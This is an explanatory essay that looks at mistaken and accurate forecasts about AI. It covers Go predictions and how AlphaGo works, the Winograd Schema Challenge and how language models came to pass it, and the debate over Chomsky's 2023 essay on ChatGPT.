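# Sceptics' mistaken forecasts about AI, from Go to language understanding

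## Go: what experts predicted before 2016, and how AlphaGo won

Between 1997 and 2023, several respected scientists and scholars said that computers were far from achieving certain things, or could never achieve them, and computers soon achieved some of them. The best-known cases concern the board game Go; the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of language understanding; an essay on ChatGPT that the linguist Noam Chomsky co-wrote in 2023; and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's public change of view that same year. People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to advance quickly often cite such cases as reasons to distrust sceptics.

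The statements fall into three kinds, and the difference matters when judging them. A *dated forecast* is a prediction that something will or will not happen by a stated time, so anyone can score it later. A *claim of a limit* is a claim that a kind of system cannot do something, with no date attached. A *claim about what a test shows* is a claim that passing a given test would require, or prove, some deeper ability. If a machine passes, people still have to decide whether it has the ability or the claim was mistaken.

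A *benchmark* is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. A *neural network* is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights rather than hand-written rules. Its makers "train" it by using data to adjust those weights. A *language model*, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained to predict text.

### Why Go looked so hard

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones by enclosing them. Go became the obvious next target for programmers in May 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.

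Deep Blue looked ahead through possible moves and replies, then scored the positions it reached. Both steps are harder in Go. A chess player has about 35 legal moves at each turn and a Go player about 250. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives the length of a game as roughly 80 moves for chess and 150 for Go. That makes about 35^80 possible sequences in chess, or 10^123, and 250^150 in Go, or 10^360. Nobody can search all the sequences in either game, but in Go the number also grows much faster over the first few moves.

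Judging who was ahead was arguably the worse problem. A chess program can make a rough estimate by adding up the pieces, counting a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. In Go all stones are alike, and their value depends on whether their group will survive. *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (The New York Times, 1997) explained that a single stone can turn one player's large enclosure into the other's.

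The programs of the time were very weak. Go has a handicap system in which the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, and among amateurs one stone makes up for a difference of about one rank. In 1998 very strong players could beat programs after giving them 25 to 30 stones, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. A prize worth more than $1 million for a program that could win without a handicap went unclaimed until the sponsor withdrew.

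### The forecasts

Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a fan of the game, gave the longest estimate. "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," he told The New York Times in July 1997, "maybe even longer." His reason was that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after learning the game for a few months.

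In the same article, David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force search (examining as many continuations as possible) "completely and utterly worthless for Go". He was claiming a limit on one method, not on computers in general. The newspaper itself made a claim about what a test shows, writing that a computer's victory over a human champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing".

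Ten years later Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the builders of Deep Blue, disagreed. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) he wrote that "a world-champion-level Go machine can be built within 10 years", using brute force. New chips, he argued, could make a single processor 100 times as fast as Deep Blue. Using 480 of these processors together would give another factor of 100, and a decade of improvement in chips would give a third. The resulting machine would be a million times as fast as Deep Blue and examine more than 100 trillion positions a second. Known methods for discarding bad lines of play early would keep the search tree to a manageable size, and the machine would store its results from local fights for reuse.

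In 2006 the French programmer Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search with his program Crazy Stone. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, describe its simplest form, in which the program plays many games from a given position to the end with random moves and uses the share of wins as the position's score. It then looks more deeply at the moves that have done well. This avoids the scoring problem because the program needs no formula for judging a position. Hsu speculated that such techniques "won't play a significant role" in a machine able to top the best humans. One contemporary critic, in Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, replied that Monte Carlo was obviously the most promising direction. Within a few years, programs that used it had reached the level of strong amateurs.

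In June 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society of computer scientists, celebrated the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. Some 33 winners of the Turing Award, the field's highest honour, were due to attend. During one panel, someone asked when computers would beat the best human Go players. Ken Thompson, co-inventor of the C programming language and a pioneer of computer chess, answered first. He recalled a chess tournament around 1980 at which everyone but him had been far too optimistic about when a machine would beat the world champion. His own guess had been 2011, which was fourteen years too late. The moderator then asked for a show of hands, starting at 90 years and coming down in steps of ten. People laughed when one man stood up for "less than 10 years", which turned out to be correct.

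The show of hands was a poor poll. People who have watched the recording disagree about what the hands meant. "Ninety years" could mean "within 90 years" or "about 90 years from now", and new hands at the 50-year mark suggest that some of the audience took it the second way. Many people never raised a hand. A fair number raised one at ten years, and some of them may have meant "ten or fewer". Thompson had also just primed the audience by warning against optimism, and most of the laureates had no special knowledge of Go.

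In March 2014 Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, beat a Japanese professional, Norimoto Yoda, with a four-stone handicap. Asked afterwards when a machine would win without one, Coulom said, "I think maybe ten years. But I do not like to make predictions." *Wired* published the exchange that May. Two months later Schaeffer and colleagues, who had written a rival program, reported that progress had slowed over the past few years. They expected programs to match human grandmasters "eventually", but without a date the forecast can't be scored.

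David Levy had perhaps the best record of anyone on the list. He bet £500 in 1968 that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years, and won. He later predicted that a program would first beat a reigning champion in 1997. He had been telling people that programs would not reach world-champion level at Go "until 2035 or thereabouts". He reasoned that strong players talk of stones having "better shape" but cannot explain or quantify it, so programmers could not extract what the experts knew. Levy gave this account, and admitted he had been wrong, in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* after AlphaGo's first victory.

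### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo, from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, avoided Levy's difficulty by learning from examples of expert play, so the experts did not have to explain their moves. It kept Monte Carlo tree search but guided it with neural networks, which Silver and colleagues trained in stages.

The AlphaGo team began by training a policy network, which takes a board position and predicts how likely a strong human would be to play each legal move. They used about 30 million positions from games on KGS, an online Go server, and adjusted the network's weights to raise the probability of the move the human had chosen. On positions held back for testing, the network predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group. The team also trained a much cruder predictor, which was right only 24.2% of the time but took 2 microseconds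 per move instead of the network's 3 milliseconds.

Because predicting human moves is a different goal from winning, the team made a copy of the policy network and had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. They adjusted its weights to make moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, without looking ahead, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move.

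The team next trained a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same final result, so a network trained on whole human games memorised them. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated about 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on one position from each. This brought the errors to 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, which showed that what the network had learned carried over to new positions. Go had looked so hard because programs lacked a quick and fairly accurate way to score a position, and the value network gave them one.

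To choose a move, AlphaGo runs many simulations from the current position. Each simulation goes down the tree of possible moves, taking the move with the highest Q + u at every step. Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through the move, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. Early on, the bonus steers the search towards moves a strong human might consider. As N grows, the bonus shrinks and the simulation results count for more.

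At the edge of the search tree, AlphaGo scores the position in two ways. The value network gives an estimate, v, and the crude predictor plays one fast game to the end, with result z. AlphaGo combines them as (1 − λ)v + λz. With λ at 0.5, which weights the two equally, the program won at least 95% of its games against variants that used only one of the scores. AlphaGo then updates Q along the path it took, and when its time is up it plays the move it has tried most often. The original network that imitated human players supplied better values of P than the stronger self-play version did. Silver and colleagues suppose that this is because humans choose among a wider range of promising moves.

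### The matches

AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone when giving it a four-stone handicap. On 5–9 October 2015 a larger version, with 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, played Fan Hui, a professional who had won the last three European championships. AlphaGo won the formal match 5–0. They also played five faster, informal games, and Fan Hui won two. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap.

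DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, along with a match against Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world. Youkyung Lee's *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (2016) reported that in February Lee Sedol was certain he would win, but less sure how he would do a year later. AlphaGo won in March by four games to one, according to Science News' *Year in review* (2016).

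Lee's confidence was understandable, because the public had seen only the games against Fan Hui, and the program had improved a great deal since then. Google DeepMind (2017) rated the October version at about 3,100 on the Elo scale, which measures relative playing strength, and the March version at about 3,700. A player rated 600 points higher should win about 97% of the time.

Ke Jie of China, then ranked first in the world, had gone further than Lee by claiming that no computer could ever outplay him. AlphaGo beat him 3–0 about a year later, in May 2017, as the South China Morning Post reported in *AlphaGo vanquishes world's top Go player, marking AI's superiority over human mind*.

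The 1997 idea that such a victory would mean computers had something like real intelligence was also wrong, since AlphaGo could only play Go. Coulom had said in 2014 that the game, however hard, had nothing to do with making a human intelligence.

### Was it a decade early?

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed the defeat of a professional was "at least a decade away". Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, repeated the phrase and attributed it to unnamed experts. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, still wrote that the win over Lee came a decade before many experts thought possible.

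The original paper gives three references for the belief that the feat was at least a decade away. Two are surveys published in 2000 and 2002, when that belief was correct, since the feat came thirteen years after the later survey. The mistaken forecast is mainly Coulom's "maybe ten years", in the third reference, a 2014 *Wired* article. He was as well placed to judge as anyone, and he missed by more than eight years. But he was one person answering a reporter after a match, and he also said then that he disliked making predictions.

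Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, made this objection within weeks of the January announcement. He knew of no rigorous effort to ask experts about the future of computer Go, and he thought the ten-year estimate rested on cherry-picked opinions. He also had counterexamples. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted superhuman play in four years. Early in 2015 Brundage had asked Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. These cases are also selected, and Brundage reported Bowling's answer only after AlphaGo had won, but they do show that expert opinion was divided.

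In the online discussion *Go and AI* (February 2015), Go players disagreed about an announcement that AI would solve Go by about 2016, and one offered to bet "a few grand" against it.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date implied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut | 1997 | A computer beats humans | About 2097 or later | Some 80 years too late |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 2007 | World-champion level | By 2017 | Correct |
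| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | Superhuman play | 2015 | About a year too early |
| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | A win without handicap | About 2024 | More than eight years too late |
| Michael Bowling | 2015 | Superhuman play | By 2020 | Correct |
| David Levy | Before 2016 | World-champion level | About 2035 | Some 19 years too late |

Whatever experts believed, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, only about a year earlier than the trend in Go programs suggested. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, said at the time that it was at least a decade ahead of the trend. But in June 2012 the program Zen held a rank of 5 dan on KGS, a strong amateur grade fewer than five stones below the best players in the world. Programs had been gaining about one stone a year, so they were on course to reach the top players by about 2017.

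That calculation is easier to make now than it was then. The estimate of the gap could be off by a stone or two, which means a year or two. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* also reports Fotland's warning that early ratings are poor data, because programs seldom played in human tournaments. And progress seemed to have stalled, with programs beating leading professionals at a four-stone handicap in 2012, 2013 and 2014. Extrapolating the long-run rate from 2014, with four stones still to gain, would have given 2018. Coulom's estimate of ten years implied that programs would improve at less than half that rate, which was pessimistic but not unreasonable after two years without a change in handicap.

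AlphaGo did jump ahead of earlier Go programs. In DeepMind's own tournament, the single-machine version rated about 960 Elo points above Crazy Stone. At roughly 230 points per amateur rank, that is about four ranks, or four years of ordinary progress. Brundage thought this comparison overstated AlphaGo's lead because it left out the newest versions of rival programs, some of which had begun to use neural networks and were improving quickly. He also argued for taking resources into account, because DeepMind had put 15 to 20 people and a large cluster of computers on a problem that others had worked on alone or in pairs. He thought a forecaster in 2014 could have allowed for the chance that a rich company would take up Go. Levy explained his own mistake in much the same way, saying he had not accounted for DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, taking on the game.

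AlphaGo met Hsu's deadline with more than a year to spare, but not by the method he had predicted. Hsu wanted a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue, but when AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. It also relied on Monte Carlo search, which Hsu had discounted. Fotland had been right in 1997 to doubt brute force, but he proposed writing human knowledge into the program by hand. His own program contained some 1,100 patterns of stones, whereas AlphaGo learned most of its patterns from games.

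## Winograd schemas: a test of common sense that fell within a decade

Few people play Go well, so a program that beats them all may have little in common with an ordinary human mind. In 2010 the Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of something nearly everyone can do, working out what a pronoun refers to. He called it the Winograd Schema Challenge, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis contained the first example.

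### How the test works

Levesque's best-known example is the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." "It" means the trophy, but replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. A *Winograd schema* is a pair of sentences like these, which differ in a word or two that changes what the pronoun refers to. The test gives a program one sentence from each pair, picked at random, and the program chooses which of two candidates the pronoun refers to.

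The pairing defeats many shortcuts. For example, a program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun will give the same answer to both sentences of a pair, so it will be right about exactly one. Because it is shown one of the two at random, it will average 50%, the same as guessing. To do better, a program has to respond to the word that changed. People score about 95%.

Levesque also ruled out pairs in which that word gives the answer away. In a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, "they" can't be the pills. In one about a racecar that zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program could pick the racecar just because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together in text. A schema had to be "Google-proof", meaning that counting which words appear together would not help.

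Levesque thought that what remained was common sense. To understand the trophy sentence, a reader has to know that an object won't go into a container if the object is too large or the container too small. Other schemas concern which of two stacked sacks has to move first, or whether a man who paid for a friend's education is hurt or ungrateful when the friend acts as though it never happened.

This claim was about what passing the test would show, and it gave no date. Two of the test's designers, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, later spelled it out with three co-authors in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). They separate the belief that a program that solved the challenge would have a reasonable amount of common-sense knowledge and be able to reason with it from the belief that such a program could also act intelligently in general. They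 had expected success to lead to machines "capable of tasks that have been considered unique to human intelligence". They now consider both beliefs false.

### From guessing to 90%

Good schemas were hard to write. Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and many promising sentences had no natural-sounding twin. The version of the collection that most researchers use has only 273 sentences. For the first round of the only contest, at a conference in New York in July 2016, the organisers therefore used 60 problems that were easier to collect. These were unpaired passages with an ambiguous pronoun, taken from existing texts such as children's books.

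Six programs entered, and the best scored 58%, according to the designers. Quartz's *Easy questions that computers are terrible at answering* reported at the time that none had been right more than half the time, while people got over 90%. Either score could have come from guessing. If each problem had two possible answers, as Quartz also reported, a program guessing at random would get at least 35 of the 60 right, or 58%, about one time in eight. The chance that at least one of six such programs would do so is slightly better than even.

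Most entrants had given their programs the specific facts needed for the published examples, and these facts did not help with new ones. The software company Nuance had offered $25,000 for a program with near-human accuracy. It withdrew the prize in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2023).

The method that worked used language models. A language model gives a probability for each word in a text, given the words before it, and multiplying these gives a probability for a whole sentence:

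P(sentence) = P(word 1) × P(word 2, given word 1) × P(word 3, given words 1 and 2) × …

A program resolves the pronoun by replacing it with each candidate in turn and picking the one that makes the more probable sentence. For example, it compares "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because the trophy is too large" with the version ending "because the suitcase is too large". This method needs no hand-written facts about trophies. If the model's choice depends only on "trophy" being a more probable word than "suitcase", it will choose the trophy in both sentences of the pair and score only 50%.

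In June 2018 a group of language models working together scored 63.7% on the full set, according to the encyclopedia article *Winograd Schema Challenge*. OpenAI's GPT-2 raised the record to about 71% in early 2019.

The next gains came from *fine-tuning*, which means taking a language model already trained on a large body of general text and training it further on examples of one task. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% by fine-tuning on pronoun problems. That November Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1% with a far larger training set called WinoGrande, made up of about 44,000 sentences in the style of Winograd schemas that they had paid people online to write. Their program scored each sentence with each candidate in turn, and training adjusted the model's weights so that the right candidate scored higher. By 2021 language models were close to human accuracy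 on every version of the test.

### A forecast that held

While scores were still near 50%, someone made a forecast about them that specified a date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the forecast in an essay announced in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). He argued that people will get no clear warning sign before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual tasks.

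Yudkowsky was at a conference where most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, and he asked them from the audience to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, one panellist suggested a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and another suggested Winograd schemas. The second panellist said that recent results were in the 50 to 60% range and would not reach "80, 90%" within two years "regardless of the techniques people use".

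Yudkowsky named neither the conference nor the speaker, but the conference was probably Beneficial AI 2017, at Asilomar in California. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) gives the programme, which includes a panel on 7 January about whether and when human-level AI will come. Demis Hassabis, whom Yudkowsky remembered being present, was one of the eight panellists, and Yudkowsky is in the group photograph. The "50, 60%" also fits the contest held six months earlier. The programme doesn't show which panellist made the forecast.

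If the date is right, the two years ended in January 2019.

| Date | Best score | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | 58% | 60 contest problems, not in pairs |
| 2017 | 70% | 70 schemas picked by hand |
| June 2018 | 63.7% | Full set of 273 |
| *January 2019* | | *The forecast's two years end* |
| May 2019 | 72.5% | Full set of 273 |
| June 2019 | 89.0% | A related set, partly unpublished schemas |
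| November 2019 | 90.1% | Full set of 273 |

The forecast was correct. At the deadline, the best score on the full set was more than 16 points below 80%, but the forecast would have been wrong if the deadline had been five months later.

The panellist's forecast is easy to remember as a miss, because programs did beat the test in 2019 and because of how Yudkowsky told the story. He wrote that "a big breakthrough" had come unexpectedly a few months after the panel, though he gave the panellist credit because the result fell short of 80%. He linked to a paper reporting 70% as an example. That figure was probably the result on 70 hand-picked schemas, and it overstated programs' progress, since the record for the full set was still below 64% more than a year later.

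The forecaster had been asked for something very unlikely to happen within two years, and gave a good answer. The answer did not imply that the test would last much longer than that, and anyone who took comfort from it in January 2019 would not have been reassured for long.

### What did the programs learn?

Some people doubted the test from the start. On 5 February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, who publicly changed his views on language models in 2023, wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" but no progress on understanding. He thought Winograd's sentence was a great example, but only one type among thousands. A prize would attract clever engineers to this narrow problem, he predicted, and nobody would take up the larger one. That April Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge.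 Kocijan, the student whose program later scored 72.5%, is the first author of the paper in which he and his co-authors concede the point.

Hofstadter was right that a program could pass without convincing people that it understood language. He expected it to rely on tricks for one kind of puzzle, which was only partly right. The fine-tuning fits that description, but the models had already learned from general text, and researchers were using the same models for many other language tasks.

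In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made the most detailed case against the scores. They attributed them to lax scoring, accidental clues in the sentences, and the huge sets of practice problems. To test these explanations, they fine-tuned a language model called RoBERTa on WinoGrande, much as Sakaguchi's team had done. It scored 89.7% on the original schemas by the usual method.

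For a stricter score, they gave a point only when the program got both twins right. Guessing then earns 25%, and a program that ignores the changed word earns nothing. RoBERTa scored 79.4%. It got 10.3% of the sentences wrong and failed 20.6% of the pairs, which means it made exactly one error in each failed pair. So in about a fifth of the pairs it chose the same candidate whichever word it saw, and in the rest it switched correctly. That is a weakness, but lax scoring can't account for most of the success.

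The researchers checked for accidental clues by deleting both candidates, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and having the program choose between trophy and suitcase. It should have had to guess, but it scored 60.7%, so some of the schemas evidently weren't Google-proof. An earlier team had found 37 sentences that simple word associations could solve, including one asking whether a roof or a fallen tree needs to be "repaired". But leaving these out lowered RoBERTa's ordinary score only to 89.5%.

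The more serious objection concerns the practice problems. No practice set could contain every fact like "steel is hard", so Elazar and colleagues held that fine-tuning should teach a model only the format of the task, and that its common sense should come from the general text it learned from earlier. To measure how much common sense models had gained from that text, they tested them without fine-tuning. They replaced the pronoun with the right noun, hid the special word, and had the model choose between, for example, "large" and "small" to complete "because the trophy is too …". When a model had to get both twins right to score a point, RoBERTa and two similar models did no better than chance. Elazar and colleagues concluded that much of the apparent common sense came from the practice problems.

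The designers accepted much of this. Kocijan and colleagues wrote that the challenge had met two of its goals, being easy for people and easy to mark, but had failed as a measure of common sense. They thought they had been wrong to assume that because people use common sense to resolve these pronouns, a computer would have to do so too. A fine-tuned model might use the fact that small things fit into large containers to resolve a pronoun, but be unable to use it for anything else. The schemas also covered too little. Only one, for example, dealt with what people believe about other people's beliefs. The designers had also decided not to make programs explain their answers, because they saw no clear way to mark the explanations.

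This shows that a high score was weak evidence of common sense, not that the models lacked it. Kocijan and colleagues based their broader view that the problem remained unsolved on other evidence, such as the nonsensical answers that language models still often gave in 2022. They also thought it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the models would solve schemas on subjects the collection had left out.

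The main reply to Elazar and colleagues is that later models did well without the practice problems. They themselves called the results of OpenAI's GPT-3 "rather impressive", because it saw at most a few dozen examples, and sometimes none, but they added that its training text had included some of the test questions. Kocijan and colleagues noted that the criticism covers only models trained for the task, not the more recent successes of models without such training. The objection about practice problems is therefore much weaker, but the worry that models have already seen the questions has grown, since the schemas have been on the web for more than a decade.

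### Harder and reworded versions

Sakaguchi's team had meant WinoGrande to be a harder test as well as a source of practice problems. They too thought that programs were getting high scores on the original without having common sense. Yejin Choi, a member of the team, told MIT Technology Review (*AI still doesn’t have the common sense to understand human language*) that the field needed "a different game plan", with techniques beyond deep learning (training large neural networks), such as structured stores of knowledge. Davis objected that many of the example pairs in the team's paper were "seriously flawed" and used pronouns in ways that English speakers would not. By 2021, language models nearly matched people on WinoGrande without the change Choi had called for. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) describes the test as less challenging for them than expected.

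The trophy sentence remained a popular example even after programs did well on the test. In an essay from around the start of 2020, reproduced in *Response to Oren Etzioni*, Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Amazon's voice assistant Alexa that his trophy was too large for his carry-on and asked what to do. Alexa didn't know. He wrote that when AI can't understand the word "it", it is hard to believe that AI is about to take over the world. By then researchers at his own institute had reached 90% on the schemas, so Alexa was a poor guide to what the best programs could do.

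Rewording gives a better check, because a program that understands a sentence should also understand a paraphrase. *WinoWhat* (2025), a collection of reworded WinoGrande sentences, cites work from 2020 in which changing the tense or gender, or substituting synonyms, disrupted models' answers to the original schemas. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, finds that language models do well on standard tests but, unlike people, often fail when the context changes slightly. One chapter draws on *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, a paper whose title states its conclusion about the schemas.

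Models also kept making simple errors outside pronoun tests. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) corrected mistakes in the answer keys of fifteen benchmarks and found that the leading models still failed some easy problems, including elementary arithmetic word problems.

Most of this evidence is about older models. Porada's experiments covered models from RoBERTa (2019) to Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024), and Vendrow and colleagues published in February 2025. The rewording results are good evidence that high scores on the original schemas overstated what those models could do, but they don't show whether the models of late 2026 have the same weakness.

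## Chomsky and Hofstadter on language models: one critic held firm, one changed his mind

After the Winograd schemas, people still argued about whether a program that gives right answers understands anything. Noam Chomsky, the most influential linguist of his time, thought right answers were largely irrelevant. On 8 March 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he published an essay about it in the New York Times with the linguist Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, who directed AI work at a technology company. Douglas Hofstadter had also been a sceptic for decades, but that summer he told an interviewer that AI terrified him.

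### What the essay claimed

In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) accepted that machines might one day surpass human minds, but wrote that real understanding "cannot" come while programs like ChatGPT dominate the field. Fortune (2023) reported the same day that Chomsky thought such AI was still far away. The essay itself gave no date, but claimed that these programs have limits. It said that they cannot explain anything, may misread certain sentences, take no moral stand, and learn real languages no more easily than ones no human could learn.

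The essay illustrates explanation with a dropped apple. It argues that a program can describe or predict the fall, but that an explanation must also include the cause and what would have happened without it, which here means that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. Talking to ChatGPT can't settle whether it explains things in this sense, because the claim was about what goes on inside the program. ChatGPT can write the sentence about gravity, but so can anyone copying from a physics textbook.

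The claim about morality rests on a conversation in which Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable for people. ChatGPT gave arguments on both sides and, when he pressed it, replied that as an AI it had no personal perspective. Chomsky and his co-authors attributed this to "the moral indifference born of unintelligence". But they had also written that ChatGPT's programmers had restricted what it could say on controversial subjects, and that an earlier chatbot, Microsoft's Tay, had flooded the internet with racist and misogynistic messages. If ChatGPT was built to avoid taking sides, its neutrality is poor evidence that it couldn't take one.

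The claim about the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to" was easier to check. The sentence means that nobody can reason with John. Chomsky and his co-authors thought a program "may well" take it to mean that John won't talk to anyone, just as "John ate" means that he ate something or other. They did not report testing this on a program. Someone tried it on ChatGPT the same morning in a MetaFilter discussion, *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023). ChatGPT answered that John was unwilling to listen and that it was difficult or impossible to communicate with him, which is roughly right. Downes (2023), in *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, also wrote that ChatGPT handled the task "just fine", but showed no test.

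The psychologist Gary Marcus defended the essay in *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, though he found it overwritten and too reliant on anecdotes. He wrote that ChatGPT's answers vary so much that "single examples prove little". That applies to both the correct answer about John and the conversation about Mars.

Marcus's deeper argument was that correct behaviour doesn't reveal what produced it. A broken clock is right twice a day without tracking time, and a program can write fluent prose by drawing on what people have written about a mostly regular world. Psychologists therefore look at errors, and at whether a skill carries over to new cases. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, objected that errors can mislead too. ChatGPT said four when asked how many legs the rear left side of a cat has, but a learning-disabled young man who got by quite well in the world gave the same answer.

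### Can language models analyse a sentence?

A better reply to Marcus would use many new examples, and linguists have since provided some. The essay predicted the mistake about John on the grounds that such programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax". Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023) tested almost exactly this ability in *Large linguistic models*, a study they later extended to newer models. They wrote 30 new sentences for each of three syntax tasks and invented 30 small vocabularies for a fourth task about sound rules, so that no model could have memorised the answers. Three graduate students in linguistics marked each answer right or wrong, and the majority decided.

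| Task | OpenAI's o1, out of 30 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw both structures of an ambiguous sentence | 19 | 10 at most |
| Draw phrases nested inside phrases of the same kind | 26 | About 11 |
| Show where a moved word came from | 28 | 6 to 8 |
| State where in a word a sound rule applies | 19 | 4 at most |

One of the ambiguous sentences was "Eliza wanted her cast out", which can mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed or a woman expelled. All four models labelled it ambiguous, but every sentence in that task was ambiguous, so a model that labelled everything ambiguous would have got full marks. Only o1 drew both structures correctly.

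The researchers also asked o1 to add another nested clause to "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented". It answered, "The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed was unprecedented." The result is hard to read but grammatical. People rarely write sentences like it, so the model must have had few examples to copy.

These results are hard to reconcile with the broken clock comparison. They show skill in applying a theory, though linguists had already worked it out and it was almost certainly in the models' training text.

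The version of o1 tested dates from September 2024, so the claim that such programs cannot explain syntax held for about eighteen months. It was a fair description of the models of the time. GPT-4, released six days after the essay, failed most of the harder tasks. In June 2023, *Large language models and (non-)linguistic recursion* (Dąbkowski and Beguš) described GPT-4 as the first model able to analyse language. By February 2025, Beguš and colleagues thought that GPT-4 could not do so consistently and that o1 might be the first model that could.

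Chomsky and colleagues had also written that nobody could learn the correct explanations "just by marinating in big data". They could still defend that claim, because o1 works through a problem in steps before it answers, and Beguš and colleagues suspect that this explains its lead.

### Impossible languages

Chomsky holds that children are born with a *universal grammar*, a set of constraints that rules out most conceivable languages and so lets children learn the rest quickly. If a program learns the impossible languages "with equal facility", he argues, we can learn nothing from it about how people learn.

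Rules based on counting words are the standard example of what the constraints forbid. To turn "The dog will bark" into a question, English speakers move the third word, "will", to the front. In "The dog in the corner will bark" they move the sixth. No rule of the form "move the nth word" works every time, because the real rule depends on how words group into phrases. Linguists have found rules based on phrases in languages all over the world, but none that can only be stated by counting words.

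As evidence, the essay linked to a 2020 paper by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, in which an older kind of neural network learned to match verbs with their subjects even in partly reversed sentences. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, ran a much broader test on GPT-2, a small relative of the models behind ChatGPT. They altered a body of English text in a dozen ways and trained five new copies of GPT-2 on each version. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or by a fixed scheme, and others reversed all or part of it. Two more moved the verb's ending four places later, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf s".

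They scored each model by its *perplexity* on new sentences from its own language. If a model gives the next word probability p, that word's surprisal is −log₂ p, and perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

GPT-2 did best on the versions closest to ordinary English and only slightly worse on reversed sentences and late endings. It did worst on random shuffles and next worst on fixed ones. GPT-2 learned the counting rule for late endings, though less well than it learned to put the ending straight after the verb. Kallini and colleagues concluded that the results strongly challenged Chomsky's claim.

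Linguists and psychologists disputed this. Hunter (2024) argued in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* that the test of late endings did not separate the effect of counting from the effect of distance. An ending four words away may be harder to place than one next to the verb, whatever rule puts it there. Linguists claim that people find counting rules harder than phrase-based rules that also reach across several words. A fair test might therefore compare an ending placed four words after the verb with one placed after the verb's object, however long the object is.

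Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, emphasised that GPT-2 had learned several of the altered versions almost as easily as English. They argued that the difficult ones would be difficult for any learner. Ten different words have 3,628,800 possible orders, and if the order is random, there is no pattern to learn. The fixed shuffles used a different order for each sentence length, so GPT-2 had to learn many scrambled languages at once. This is a good objection to treating GPT-2's difficulty with the shuffles as evidence of a human-like bias.

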